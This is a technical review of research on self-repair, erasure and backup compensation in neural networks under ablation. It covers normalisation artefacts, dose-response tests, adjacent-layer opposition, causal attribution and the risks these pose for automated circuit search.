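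The amount of rescaling depends on what the experimenter substitutes for the missing output. Rushing and Nanda compared three replacements for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The table shows the share of these tokens on which $S/S'$ was above one, meaning that the normalisation enlarged the remaining logit.

| Replacement | Tokens with a ratio above one |
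|---|---|
| Output on unrelated text (resample) | 90.66% |
| Average output (mean) | 98.75% |
| Zeros | 100% |

These percentages measure how often the stream shrank, not by how much. For another head in the model's last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token. Only the final normalisation could have caused this. However, zero ablation isn't always the most extreme choice. For one head in GPT-2 small, all three replacements changed the normalisation factor by similar amounts.

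Resample ablation does best on this test, but it can still put the network in a state that no prompt would produce. In Chinchilla 7B, a replacement might make layer 18 promote "Paris" at the end of a sentence about Honus Wagner, while all earlier positions still refer to him. Late MLP layers might then oppose "Paris" instead of "baseball", which would look like weaker opposition to "baseball". Averaging over 15 prompts reduces the influence of any single wrong answer, but most replacements probably promote some wrong answer.

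Rushing and Nanda originally assumed that models repair themselves on purpose. After finding the normalisation effect, they thought many cases of self-repair might be uninteresting side effects of putting a network in an unfamiliar state. They recommend freezing the normalisation, replacing a component's output only along selected routes to later components, or avoiding zero ablation. They stress that they have not shown that all self-repair is a side effect.

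Self-repair has appeared under resample, mean and zero ablation, so it doesn't depend on one kind of replacement. The amount of repair may well depend on the replacement, though, so the 70% figure holds only for the resample ablation that McGrath and colleagues used.

### Disturbances of the same size

Later layers might also respond to any large disturbance of the residual stream. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* tests this possibility in a model that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process a sequence by updating a running state. To create a control disturbance the same size as an ablation, the experimenters calculated the change that mean ablation of a block would make to the residual stream, shuffled its entries and added the result instead of ablating the block.

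In tests of MambaVision on 50,000 images, shuffled changes did about as much damage as real ablations of single blocks. The most damaging ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, and shuffling at the same block lowered it by 1.29 points. Someone who had run only the ablation would have called this block the most important in the model. In DeiT-Small, an attention-only classifier, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones, so the control can detect a loss of content. Any such difference is likely to be smaller in MambaVision, because losing one block lowers its accuracy by only about a third of a point on average.

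The results were different when the experimenters removed all six attention blocks together. Accuracy fell by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the six separate losses. Shuffled changes that kept the alignment between the blocks lowered accuracy by only 7.8 points, about 2.5 times the sum of their separate losses. The network apparently performs well without any one of these blocks but not without all six, and most of the extra damage depends on what the blocks computed. For pairs of neighbouring blocks, by contrast, aligned shuffled changes reproduced most of the extra damage.

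The choice of replacement also affects the size of the disturbance. If a block's outputs vary around an average, two outputs from different inputs are typically about $\sqrt{2}$ times as far apart as one output is from the average. Resample ablation inserts more natural values than mean ablation, but it therefore disturbs the stream more. In MambaVision, resample ablation did significantly more damage than mean ablation for seven of the twelve blocks and significantly less for none.

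McGrath and colleagues did not include a size-matched control. Their regression shows that the response grows with the ablated layer's direct effect, but this doesn't rule out a response to the size of the disturbance. On prompts where layer 23 writes a longer vector, both its direct effect and the disturbance caused by removing it may be larger.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* provides the closest control in a language model. Out of 5,000 sets of three heads in GPT-2 small, it selected 16 that matched the name movers in damage, displacement and depth. Removing these sets did not reveal the known backup heads (the AUC was about 0.40, compared with 0.94 for the real name movers). The 0.94 is high partly because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing those same name movers. The 0.40 is more informative, since it shows that equally harmful ablations elsewhere don't produce the same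 response. A general reaction to disturbance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the backup heads in GPT-2 small, but the question remains open for the MLP layers in Chinchilla 7B.

### Following the winning token

The leading token ranks first partly because many contributions happen to raise its logit. If an ablation only scrambled the later layers' outputs, the token would tend to lose some of these contributions and its logit would fall. This bias generally makes compensation harder to find, and it cannot explain why layer 20 promoted the leading token more.

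The way of measuring could help to explain the result for the MLP layers. When a layer opposes the leading token, scrambling its output moves its contribution towards zero, and the compensatory effect counts this as repair. Scrambling could reproduce the close relation at layer 23 only if it were stronger on prompts where that layer had contributed more. Shuffling the entries of the change at layer 23 would test this explanation. If the MLP layers' opposition weakened just as much as after the real ablation, their response would not depend on the loss of the signal for "baseball".

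Following one token also gives an incomplete picture of what the MLP layers do. McGrath and colleagues ask in their list of open questions whether the opposition would look like a recalibration of the prediction if they considered more tokens. If so, the drop in the leading token's logit would be part of a wider adjustment, and "erasure" would be a misleading name for it.

### Reading layers through the final unembedding

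With $\sigma$ fixed, direct effects are exact shares of the logit, so the method cannot create compensation through an arithmetic error, but it can attribute a repair to the wrong layer. If attention layer 19 restored the information that the question is about sport, and layer 20 used it to promote "baseball", the whole response would appear at layer 20.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether a Hydra effect also exists for features that later layers use, and Rushing and Nanda call their focus on direct effects a strong limitation. This objection doesn't affect the total of about 70%, because any repair of the leading token's logit must eventually appear in some layer's direct effect or in the normalisation. But it weakens the conclusion that ablations affect only a few later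 layers, because a layer can change a great deal without changing that logit.

### Ablating whole layers

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that whole layers are probably too coarse a unit. Ablating single heads also leads to self-repair, but the percentage restored may depend on the unit. Suppose some heads in a layer add 4 logits to "baseball" and others subtract 1, giving a direct effect of 3. If later layers restore 70% of the positive part and do not respond to the negative part, they restore 2.8 logits. That would be 93% of the layer's direct effect, although the later layers restored only 70% of the positive part.

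## Is compensation a reaction to damage or the release of opposition already present?

A recovered logit doesn't show whether a later layer has started to promote the token or has only opposed it less. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy model. It has an input $u$, an early component whose output $x$ equals $u$, and a later component that reads both and adds $f(x,u)$. The output is

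$$y = x + f(x,u).$$

To ablate the early component, the experimenter sets $x$ to 0. McGrath and colleagues look for functions $f$ that keep the output unchanged when this happens, so that the total effect is zero. They give two:

- Erasure: $f = -x$. The later component always cancels the early one, so the output is 0 both before and after the ablation.
- Self-repair: $f = 0$ as long as $x = u$, and $f = u$ otherwise. The later component adds nothing in the intact network and supplies all of $u$ after the ablation, so the output is $u$ both times.

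"Self-repair" has a narrower meaning here than usual because this solution is purely backup. Erasure only requires the later component to read $x$, but backup also requires a separate source of information about $u$, because $x$ no longer carries that information after the ablation. The Chinchilla 7B experiment left such a source in place at the earlier tokens.

### Tests that separate erasure from backup

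The later layers of Chinchilla 7B restored only part of the loss, so a partial version of the toy model matches the real results more closely. Suppose $u = 1$ and the later component compensates for 0.7 of it. Under erasure, the later component always adds $-0.7x$, as in Rushing and Nanda's example. Under backup, it adds nothing in the intact network and 0.7 after the ablation.

| Output of the network | Erasure | Backup |
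|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 1 + 0 = 1.0 |
| Early component removed | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 |
| Early component removed, later one frozen | 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Later component removed | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |

The direct, total and compensatory effects (1.0, 0.3 and 0.7) are the same in both networks. Freezing the later component at its intact output raises the loss to 1.0 in both. This test measures how much protection a response gives, but cannot distinguish erasure from backup.

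The two networks differ on three other measurements. In the intact network, the later component contributes −0.7 to the output under erasure and nothing under backup. Removing it alone raises the output by 0.7 under erasure and changes nothing under backup. Removing both components lowers the output by 0.3 under erasure, the same as removing the early one alone, but by 1.0 under backup.

The losses from the two separate removals add up to −0.4 under erasure (a loss of 0.3 minus a gain of 0.7) and 0.3 under backup. The loss from removing both components together exceeds this sum by 0.7 in both networks, so the excess is not evidence of backup. The useful comparison is between the joint loss and the loss from removing the early component alone.

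The only measurement available for Chinchilla 7B is from the intact network. In that clean run, the MLP layers oppose the leading token, which fits the erasure column. Attention layer 20 could fit either column, because the measurements don't separate its heads. Ablating layers 18 and 20 together would help distinguish the two, although the result would also include whatever layer 20 normally contributes. Layers after 20 might also respond, a possibility the toy model leaves out.

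### Weakening a signal in steps

Deleting an output gives two measurements, one with the signal and one without, and many functions could fit both. Ahmad and colleagues therefore weaken the signal in steps. They argue that self-repair comes from fixed couplings between components, which are already active in the intact model, and that no component switches on when another fails.

In the true/false task that they gave their four models, each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. The score is the mean logit of the tokens for the correct verdict minus the mean logit of the tokens for the wrong one. Ahmad and colleagues set the activation of a "core" neuron (one of the one or two that carry just over half of this score) to

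$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta,$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the statement in the prompt. They call $\lambda$ the dose.

Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, and the model is reading the true one. A dose of 1 leaves the activation at 6. A dose of 0 sets it to 4, which favours neither verdict, and a dose of −1 sets it to 2, the value for the false statement. Zero ablation corresponds to a dose of −2, so it inserts a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement produces. If the two activations had been 6 and −6, zero ablation would have been a dose of 0 and removed the signal. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ordinary ablations apply a different dose to each prompt, without the experimenter choosing it.

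To measure a later unit's contribution at a given dose, they replace its activation with the one it has on the partner statement when the core is held at the mirror-image dose. If the score falls, the unit was supporting the correct verdict, and if it rises, the unit was opposing it. This measures the unit's total effect, so it can detect units that act through other components.

They found that, within the range of natural activations, a unit's contribution roughly follows a straight line, which they call the affine law:

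$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what unit $r$ contributes when the core's signal is gone, and $\gamma_r$ is what the core's signal adds to this in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative $\gamma_r$ a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal gets weaker. A unit with a positive $\gamma_r$ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

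They tested 81 units that could receive the core's signal: single MLP neurons, single output channels of attention heads, and directions obtained by decomposing weight matrices. Sixty-eight had a slope reliably different from zero, and of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

The claim that 68 units follow the law is therefore about their slopes, not about how closely the measurements fit the lines. When Ahmad and colleagues allowed different intercepts for true and false statements, the median explained variance was between 82% and 91%, depending on the model. With a single intercept, the explained variance was below 15% for several of the 68 units.

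A line through three doses can fit well by chance, so they fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them against contributions measured at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 9% of a unit's range of response, and the out-of-sample $R^2$ ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 across models.

### What a straight line rules out

A component that switches on when a signal fails would give a different pattern. Suppose it contributes nothing until the dose falls below 0.25 and then contributes 0.7. Its contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 would be 0, 0.7 and 0.7. The best-fitting straight line through these points predicts 0.29 at a dose of 0.5, where the true value is 0. The error is 42% of the response range, far more than the typical error Ahmad and colleagues found.

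However, Ahmad and colleagues fitted averages over several hundred pairs of statements. If a unit switched on at a different dose for each pair, and those doses were spread evenly over the range, the average would also follow a straight line. Showing the response for individual pairs would distinguish the two possibilities. They note that the test supports a smooth response but doesn't rule out smooth curves other than a line.

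A more important limitation is that backup can increase gradually as the early signal weakens, instead of switching on all at once. In the partial toy model, the later component could add $0.7(u - x)$, which is 0 in the intact network, 0.35 when $x$ falls to half and 0.7 when $x$ is gone. Plotted against $x$, this is a straight line with the same slope as the erasure line, $-0.7x$, and the two differ only in height. Under erasure, the later component contributes nothing once the early signal is gone ($\mathrm{own}_r = 0$), while under graded backup it contributes nothing in the intact network ($\mathrm{own}_r = -\gamma_r$).

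The lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted include examples of both reaction and release. The table below gives the contributions of three counterweights, in logits, calculated from the lines' intercepts and slopes.

| Unit | Intact model (dose 1) | Signal removed (dose 0) | Opposite signal (dose −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 4049 in layer 21, Llama | −0.011 | 0.000 | +0.011 |
| Neuron 13033 in layer 27, Qwen | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
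| Neuron 4907 in layer 24, Mistral | +0.002 | +0.095 | +0.188 |

The Llama neuron behaves almost exactly like the erasure solution, though its effect is tiny. The Qwen neuron strongly opposes the correct verdict, but only 39% of this opposition depends on the core. The rest remains without the core's signal, so it must come from information that reaches the neuron by other routes. The Mistral neuron contributes almost nothing in the intact model and supports the correct verdict once the core's signal is removed, as a backup component would.

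By the same calculation, about nine of the 52 counterweights have a positive contribution in the intact model, though most of these contributions are very small. Ahmad and colleagues would still say that the Mistral neuron shows a standing coupling, because the core's signal lowers the neuron's contribution by 0.093 in the intact model and removing the signal ends that reduction. They would be right, but the same is true of every graded backup. Their results are good evidence that units respond in proportion to a signal they always receive, but they don't show that every compensating unit opposed the correct answer before the ablation.

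The same ambiguity affects their test on GPT-2 small. Of the ten heads that the intervention could reach, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. They conclude that the backup reported in this model is the release of a coupling already active in the intact model. But a head with a negative slope could already have been promoting the right name in the intact model, and four of the eight backup heads did behave much like name movers there.

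### Predicting the response from the weights

If the coupling exists before any intervention, it should be visible in the model's weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction a core neuron writes to with the directions each later unit reads from, measuring their alignment by cosine similarity relative to 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Units with stronger alignment tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across all 81 units and between 0.55 and 0.82 within each model.

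This makes it unlikely that the slopes are just a product of the intervention, because the alignment is calculated without running the model. But the prediction covers only the order of the slopes' sizes, not their signs or exact values, and it correlates about as strongly with the units' contributions in the intact model. It also cannot distinguish erasure from graded backup, since the later unit has to read the early component's output in both cases.

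### How far the dose results reach

The evidence comes from one task, with a verdict at a single position, and Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the law holds for other tasks, especially text generation. They selected units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, such as "genuine" and "wrong", so the ratio of 52 to 16 describes only those units. Units with no readable connection to such words may also compensate.

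Most of the lines also fail outside the natural range. Beyond a dose of −1 the response levels off, and only ten of the 68 units stay on their lines. Some ordinary ablations fall in this outer range, as zero ablation did in the example above, so the law predicts little about their effects. Several of the most striking results also come from this range. For example, the Qwen neuron in the table starts to support the correct verdict only after the intervention passes the value for the opposite statement.

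In the three models with two core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that later units responded more when both core neurons were weakened than when only one was. At low doses, the joint response was larger than the sum of the separate ones. Their explanation is that when they weakened only one core neuron, the other still supplied part of the signal. Single ablations can therefore underestimate how strongly a later unit depends on a signal that several components share.

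They also leave open how the response reaches the output. The units may produce different activations because their inputs have changed, or later components may use the units' output differently. Either would appear in the total effect as a change in the units' contribution.

### Adjacent layers that partly reverse each other

Patrawala and colleagues found opposition between layers without ablating anything. They compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what every other layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens of text. A "layer" here is an attention layer and its MLP layer together. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

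In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the outputs of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, with values as low as −0.4. The outputs of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions. For independent random vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions, even −0.1 would be about six standard deviations from zero. Still, at a similarity of −0.2, most of the later layer's output goes in other directions, and it removes only a fifth of what the earlier layer added if the two outputs have the same length.

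The pattern develops during training. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training, visible in the middle layers after 21%, and stronger later. The MLP layers appear to do most of the reversing, since their outputs tend to oppose those of both the MLP layer and the attention layer before them. The outputs of attention layers tend to align with one another.

A negative similarity could come from a shared cause, as in the earlier example where two components both read a third. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution in the next layer's input from zero to twice its normal size. As the contribution grew, the next layer wrote against it more, and the similarity changed almost linearly. This shows that the next layer responds to the contribution itself. It doesn't quite show that the amount removed is proportional to the amount written, because cosine similarity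 doesn't measure vector length.

When Patrawala and colleagues removed the contribution entirely, the similarity often became positive, most strongly in the earlier layers. If the next layer had only stopped erasing, the similarity would have been about zero. It also wrote some of the missing content, so the response included both release and backup. A single linear function can describe both. In the toy model, a later component that adds $0.2 - 0.7x$ contributes −0.5 in the intact network ($x = 1$) and +0.2 after the ablation ($x = 0$). Of the 0.7 it restores, 0.5 is release of erasure and 0.2 is a new contribution. They caution that complete removal puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, and that the backup may come from a separate self-repair mechanism.

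The reversal is also selective. Calculating how the next layer responds to a small change in each direction of its input shows which parts of the earlier layer's output it removes. In adjacent pairs with the negative pattern, the responses clustered around −1 and +0.5 for the directions that made up most of the earlier layer's output. A response of −1 means that the next layer fully cancels an addition in that direction, while +0.5 means that it adds half as much again. In pairs without the pattern, the responses clustered around zero.

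Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. After the final "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove the wrong ones. They did not test this idea. If it is right, opposition between layers is useful in ordinary processing and doesn't need to be explained as protection against damage.

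But self-repair doesn't require this kind of reversal, because GPT-2 shows self-repair without it. The comparison of adjacent layers averages over whole vectors and many tokens, so particular heads and neurons can still erase even when the average shows no pattern. The Phi models also lacked the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues suspect dropout may be the reason, since GPT-2 and Phi-3 both have it in their design.

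The adjacent-layer pattern also fits the best-known result in Chinchilla 7B poorly. The pattern is strongest in the first two-thirds of a network, but the responses to ablating attention layer 23 come from the last third. Patrawala and colleagues did not test Chinchilla, so this comparison assumes that it resembles the five model families with the pattern.

### Tasks that are still undone

Backup could also arise without any mechanism for detecting damage. Rushing and Nanda propose an explanation based on what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer reduces the error that earlier layers left in the prediction. Suppose an early component writes a signal that a name needs to be copied, and several later heads can copy it. The earliest of these heads copies the name and writes a signal that the task is complete. If an experimenter ablates that head, the signal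 to copy remains in the residual stream and the next suitable head copies the name.

The graded backup in the toy model, $0.7(u - x)$, is a simple version of this. The later component adds 0.7 times the difference between the amount needed, $u$, and the amount already present, $x$. If the early component overshoots, with $x = 1.5$ when $u = 1$, the same rule gives −0.35, so the later component erases part of the excess. A layer that corrects errors could therefore look like a backup on some prompts and an eraser on others.

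Rushing and Nanda offer several pieces of evidence for the hypothesis. In one experiment, they added an attention head's output to its own input and ran the head again. One head in GPT-2 medium had a direct effect that fell in proportion to how much of its output they had added, which is consistent with the output containing a signal that the task was complete. Other heads had a larger direct effect, and some showed a mixture. Adding this much, three times the head's output in one test, also shrinks the rest of the input when the model normalises it, which could lower the head's effect without any such signal.

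More evidence comes from the names task in GPT-2 small. The backup name movers copy names in ordinary text even without an ablation. Rushing and Nanda also gave them the earlier residual stream that the name movers read. The backup heads then copied names in the task, which they normally don't do. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal and that something between them normally removes it. The name movers are the obvious candidates, but the intervention is equivalent to deleting the output of every component in between, so it doesn't isolate their effect.

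There is also evidence against the hypothesis as a general account. Rushing and Nanda point out that some tasks depend on circuits of specialised heads, which several layers could not easily repeat. In their informal observations, previous-token and induction heads didn't seem to be repaired, and these heads may likewise be dedicated to basic tasks. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads may not work iteratively.

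### Hiding a signal from selected heads

Gupta and colleagues tested a simple version of this account. If a backup head stays inactive because it reads a retrieval head's output directly, removing that output from the backup head's input should be enough to activate it. In the six Pythia models, they removed the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads, while all other components still received it. They call this a path cut and compared it with ordinary ablation.

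After ordinary ablation, the selected backup heads contributed more to the right name on average, but after the path cut their contribution barely changed or fell slightly. The path cut did make the copy-suppression heads oppose the right name less.

The copy suppression result fits the release account, because these heads read the signal they oppose. The backup heads must be responding to something else that changes after the ablation. An intermediate component might read the retrieval heads' output and write the signal that keeps the backup heads inactive. Iterative inference could then still be right, but the route would be less direct. The path cut therefore rules out only the version in which each backup head directly reads the output of the heads it can replace. It also shows a limit of predicting responses from weight alignment, which covers only direct connections.

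Both kinds of head can respond gradually, so a gradual response doesn't distinguish them. When Gupta and colleagues removed the ten strongest retrieval heads of Pythia-410M one at a time, the backup response grew as copy suppression weakened, and suppression was almost gone by the tenth removal.

Release and backup can also affect each other. In Pythia-1B, a single backup head supplied most of the response to an ablation, and the copy-suppression heads released no opposition. When Gupta and colleagues held that backup head at its intact output, the model's output worsened by only 0.10 logits, although the attention heads' combined response had been about 1.1. When they also held the copy-suppression heads at their intact outputs, it worsened by a further 0.94. The likely explanation is that the backup head normally restores the signal for the right name, so the suppression heads keep opposing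 it, but without this backup the signal stays weak and they oppose it less. A component that releases no opposition in one experiment may therefore still compensate when another response is missing.

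## What can ablating a layer show about its importance?

Suppose ablating an attention layer lowers the leading token's logit by only 0.2. The model might barely use the layer on this prompt. But the layer might also contribute a lot, with later layers making up for most of its loss after the ablation. Or it might write a strong signal that later layers mostly erase in the intact model, so removing the layer has little effect on the logit.

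The total effect can't separate these cases, but other measurements can. The numbers below are invented and in logits:

| | Barely used layer | Compensated layer | Mostly erased layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer's direct effect in the intact model | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Later layers' contribution in the intact model | 0 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Later layers' contribution after the ablation | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Fall in the logit after the ablation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
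| Fall if the later layers are removed too | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

A barely used layer has a small direct effect in the intact model, unlike a layer that is backed up or erased. To distinguish backup from erasure, one can measure the later layers' contributions in the intact model and the loss from removing those layers as well. Real layers can be a mixture, as layer 18 of Chinchilla 7B seems to be.

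A layer with small direct and total effects may still do useful work. For example, two early layers might both supply information that only later layers use, such as the fact that the prompt is about sport. Neither early layer would have much direct effect, and ablating one would do little harm while the other remained.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a layer's importance. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that some components have a real effect on only a single prompt, for instance because they respond to one particular name, so their average effect is small.

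### Which layer is responsible for the answer?

Suppose layer A supplies "baseball" in the intact model, and layer B would supply it if A were ablated. McGrath and colleagues ask whether A or the components that compensate for it should count as responsible, and suggest that Halpern's work on actual causality might help. Actual causality concerns the causes of a particular event rather than general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, classifies the Hydra effect as preemption, in which one cause produces an outcome and so prevents another from producing it.

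*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a standard example of preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's would have. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the usual test of whether the outcome depended on it. Halpern's definition lets us hold other facts as they actually were while we change the suspected cause. If we remove Suzy's throw but hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not, because the bottle shatters without it whichever facts we hold fixed. In the network, A is a cause of the answer if ablating it changes the answer while B's output is held at its value in the intact model. B is not a cause if it contributed nothing in the intact model.

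The definition works less well for erasure. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival, even though there would have been no poison without the antidote. Similarly, if MLP layers oppose "baseball" only because A promotes it, freezing their opposition can make A look essential to the answer.

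Halpern avoids this conclusion by excluding abnormal situations, such as the assassin adding poison without the antidote. However, *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) raises a similar objection to the treatment of Suzy and Billy. In the standard model, Billy never misses an intact bottle, so the test that identifies Suzy as the cause relies on a situation the model could not produce. Ablating A and freezing B may also put a network in a state that no prompt would produce. A researcher applying the theory therefore has to decide which artificial states are legitimate comparisons.

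A matters for explaining how the intact model reached "baseball", but B doesn't. A researcher who wants to stop the model from saying "baseball" has to deal with both.

### The risk for automated circuit search

A circuit is a set of connected components that together perform a task. Some automated methods search for circuits by ablating components and keeping those with a large total effect. McGrath and colleagues warn that ranking components this way does not fully reflect the structure of the intact network. For example, a search could discard component A because component B compensates for its loss. If A stays ablated, B becomes important and the search keeps it, so the resulting circuit describes how the network gets the answer without A.

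If B fully compensates for the loss of A, ablating A has no effect on the output, just as preventing Suzy's throw doesn't save the bottle. Mueller's claim that simple ablations would find the first component in such a pair and miss only the backup is therefore true only if the repair is partial.

Testing combinations of components would find both, but there are too many combinations to test. Chinchilla 7B has only 64 attention and MLP layers, but these form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 groups of three. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set of components step by step instead of trying every combination. He also recommends both removing a component's signal where it is normally present and adding it where it is normally absent.

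Inserting a layer's output into a run on an unrelated prompt can help distinguish compensation from erasure. With the compensated layer in the table, the logit of "baseball" should rise by about 2.0. With the mostly erased layer, it would rise by only about 0.2, because later layers would remove most of the inserted signal. But the test fails if the backup also corrects for excess signal, because it would then reduce the inserted signal too.

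### When direct and indirect effects cancel

Ablating small components one at a time is expensive. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron activations, and measuring the total effect of each one takes a separate run. Kramár and colleagues studied a cheaper method called attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate for component $n$ is

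$$\hat{I}(n) = \left(n_{\text{other}} - n_{\text{clean}}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n},$$

where $n_{\text{clean}}$ and $n_{\text{other}}$ are the component's outputs on the original prompt and on another one, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the model's performance. The gradient is the one on the original prompt.

Self-repair makes this estimate sensitive to small errors. If ablating a component has a direct effect of −2.0 and an indirect effect of +1.8, the total effect is −0.2. If the method gets the direct effect right but overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, it calculates a total of −2.0 + 1.98 = −0.02. This is a tenth of the true size, so the search may permanently exclude the component.

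Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop. They run one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, which is equivalent to holding its output fixed. They then average the absolute values of the estimates, with a small correction for the pass that blocks the component's own layer.

Suppose a network has 32 layers, and one layer other than the component's own supplies the entire indirect effect in the example. Blocking that layer gives an estimate with a magnitude of 2.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 30 gives 0.02. The corrected average is (2.0 + 30 × 0.02)/31, or about 0.08, which is four times the original estimate but still below the true 0.2.

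They tested the method on neurons in Pythia-12B, using a prompt that asks which country Barcelona is in. For two of the three worst misses that GradDrop corrected, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which fits the cancellation explanation. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its miss must have had another cause, perhaps cancellation between indirect paths. The problem also varies from prompt to prompt, so GradDrop helps less when the estimates are averaged over many prompts.

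GradDrop mainly corrects errors in estimating a component's total effect. The total effect can itself be misleadingly small when another layer compensates for the ablation. GradDrop partly helps with this too, because some of its estimates hold the compensating layer fixed. But Kramár and colleagues propose using these estimates only to choose candidates, then measuring each candidate's total effect. A strongly compensated component could therefore be chosen as a candidate and still rank low once its total effect is measured.

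### Do the most important components still stand out?

McGrath and colleagues note that automated ablations still give some information about importance, because later layers typically restore only part of what the ablation removed. Ablation can also identify the most important components if they matter far more than the rest, since they can lose most of their apparent importance and still rank near the top. Kramár and colleagues cite several case studies in which a small part of the network drove a complex behaviour.

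The errors are then most likely among borderline components. Suppose a search keeps every layer with a total effect of at least 0.5, and consider three layers:

- The first contributes 4.0 directly and later layers restore 70%, so its total effect is 1.2 and the search keeps it.
- Another contributes 1.5 with the same share restored, so its total effect is 0.45 and the search discards it.
- The last contributes only 0.6 but nothing compensates for it, so the search keeps it.

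This defence of ablation as a first pass is reasonable, but it assumes that the network doesn't repair the loss of strong components much better than the loss of weak ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. In the three smaller Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested, the network restored the whole contribution of a group of heads, so there was no loss to detect.

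Mueller also argues that the missed components may not be a random sample. If models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation studies will consistently underestimate the more redundant kinds. He concedes that multiple causes in a neural network usually add up, so each one makes a measurable difference. When he wrote, nobody had shown that large language models contain groups of components that are all active at once and fully redundant.

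### The risk in reading a layer through the unembedding

Researchers could instead measure direct effects, which avoid compensation because they come from the intact model, and which take little compute to calculate. But if later layers undo part of a layer's output, its direct effect overstates how much of that output reaches the prediction, as it did for the layer-0 head in GELU-4L. McGrath and colleagues recommend also considering the effect of the MLP layers that respond to the output.

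Erasure also makes individual neurons harder to interpret. Researchers often interpret a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that MLP neurons that perform erasure may have no clear meaning in terms of the input, because they respond to the model's own computations. For example, a neuron that opposes whatever the model is about to predict could be active on texts about unrelated topics, such as baseball, Paris and tax law.

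Measuring direct effects misses components that only prepare information for others. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, which can continue numbered lists. An earlier study traced this ability to an internal feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but the circuit it found had nothing feeding into that feature. Mueller repeated the search using the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. He found features upstream of it that detect individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

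However, tracing each step separately can make a component look more important to the answer than it is. In an example Mueller borrows from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an attention layer may strongly affect an MLP layer that strongly affects the logit, while the attention layer's own contribution to the logit cancels most of that effect.

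### What removing several layers together adds

According to McGrath and colleagues, Veit and colleagues (2016) removed layers from residual image classifiers before the Hydra effect had a name. They concluded that the networks behave like collections of shallower ones, in which layers often do not depend on one another. A signal can pass through each residual layer or skip it, so a ten-layer network has 1,024 possible paths, and removing one layer leaves 512. On this view, a network can tolerate the loss of a layer without any other layer responding to it.

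Accordion, the language model that runs some of its layers twice, provides more detailed results on joint removal. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*, measured how much the model's prediction error increased when they removed the second pass through selected layers. The costs below are in thousandths of a nat per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability):

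| Layers whose second pass was removed | Sum of separate costs | Cost of joint removal | Joint cost as a share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | 24.65 | 8.07 | 33% |
| 10, 11, 12 | 19.79 | 3.61 | 18% |
| 13, 14, 15 | 8.00 | 1.23 | 15% |
| 16, 17, 18 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 29% |
| 7, 11, 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 | 101% |
| 8, 12, 16 | 15.27 | 15.81 | 103% |
| 9, 13, 17 | 12.15 | 12.19 | 100% |
| 10, 14, 18 | 9.56 | 9.13 | 96% |

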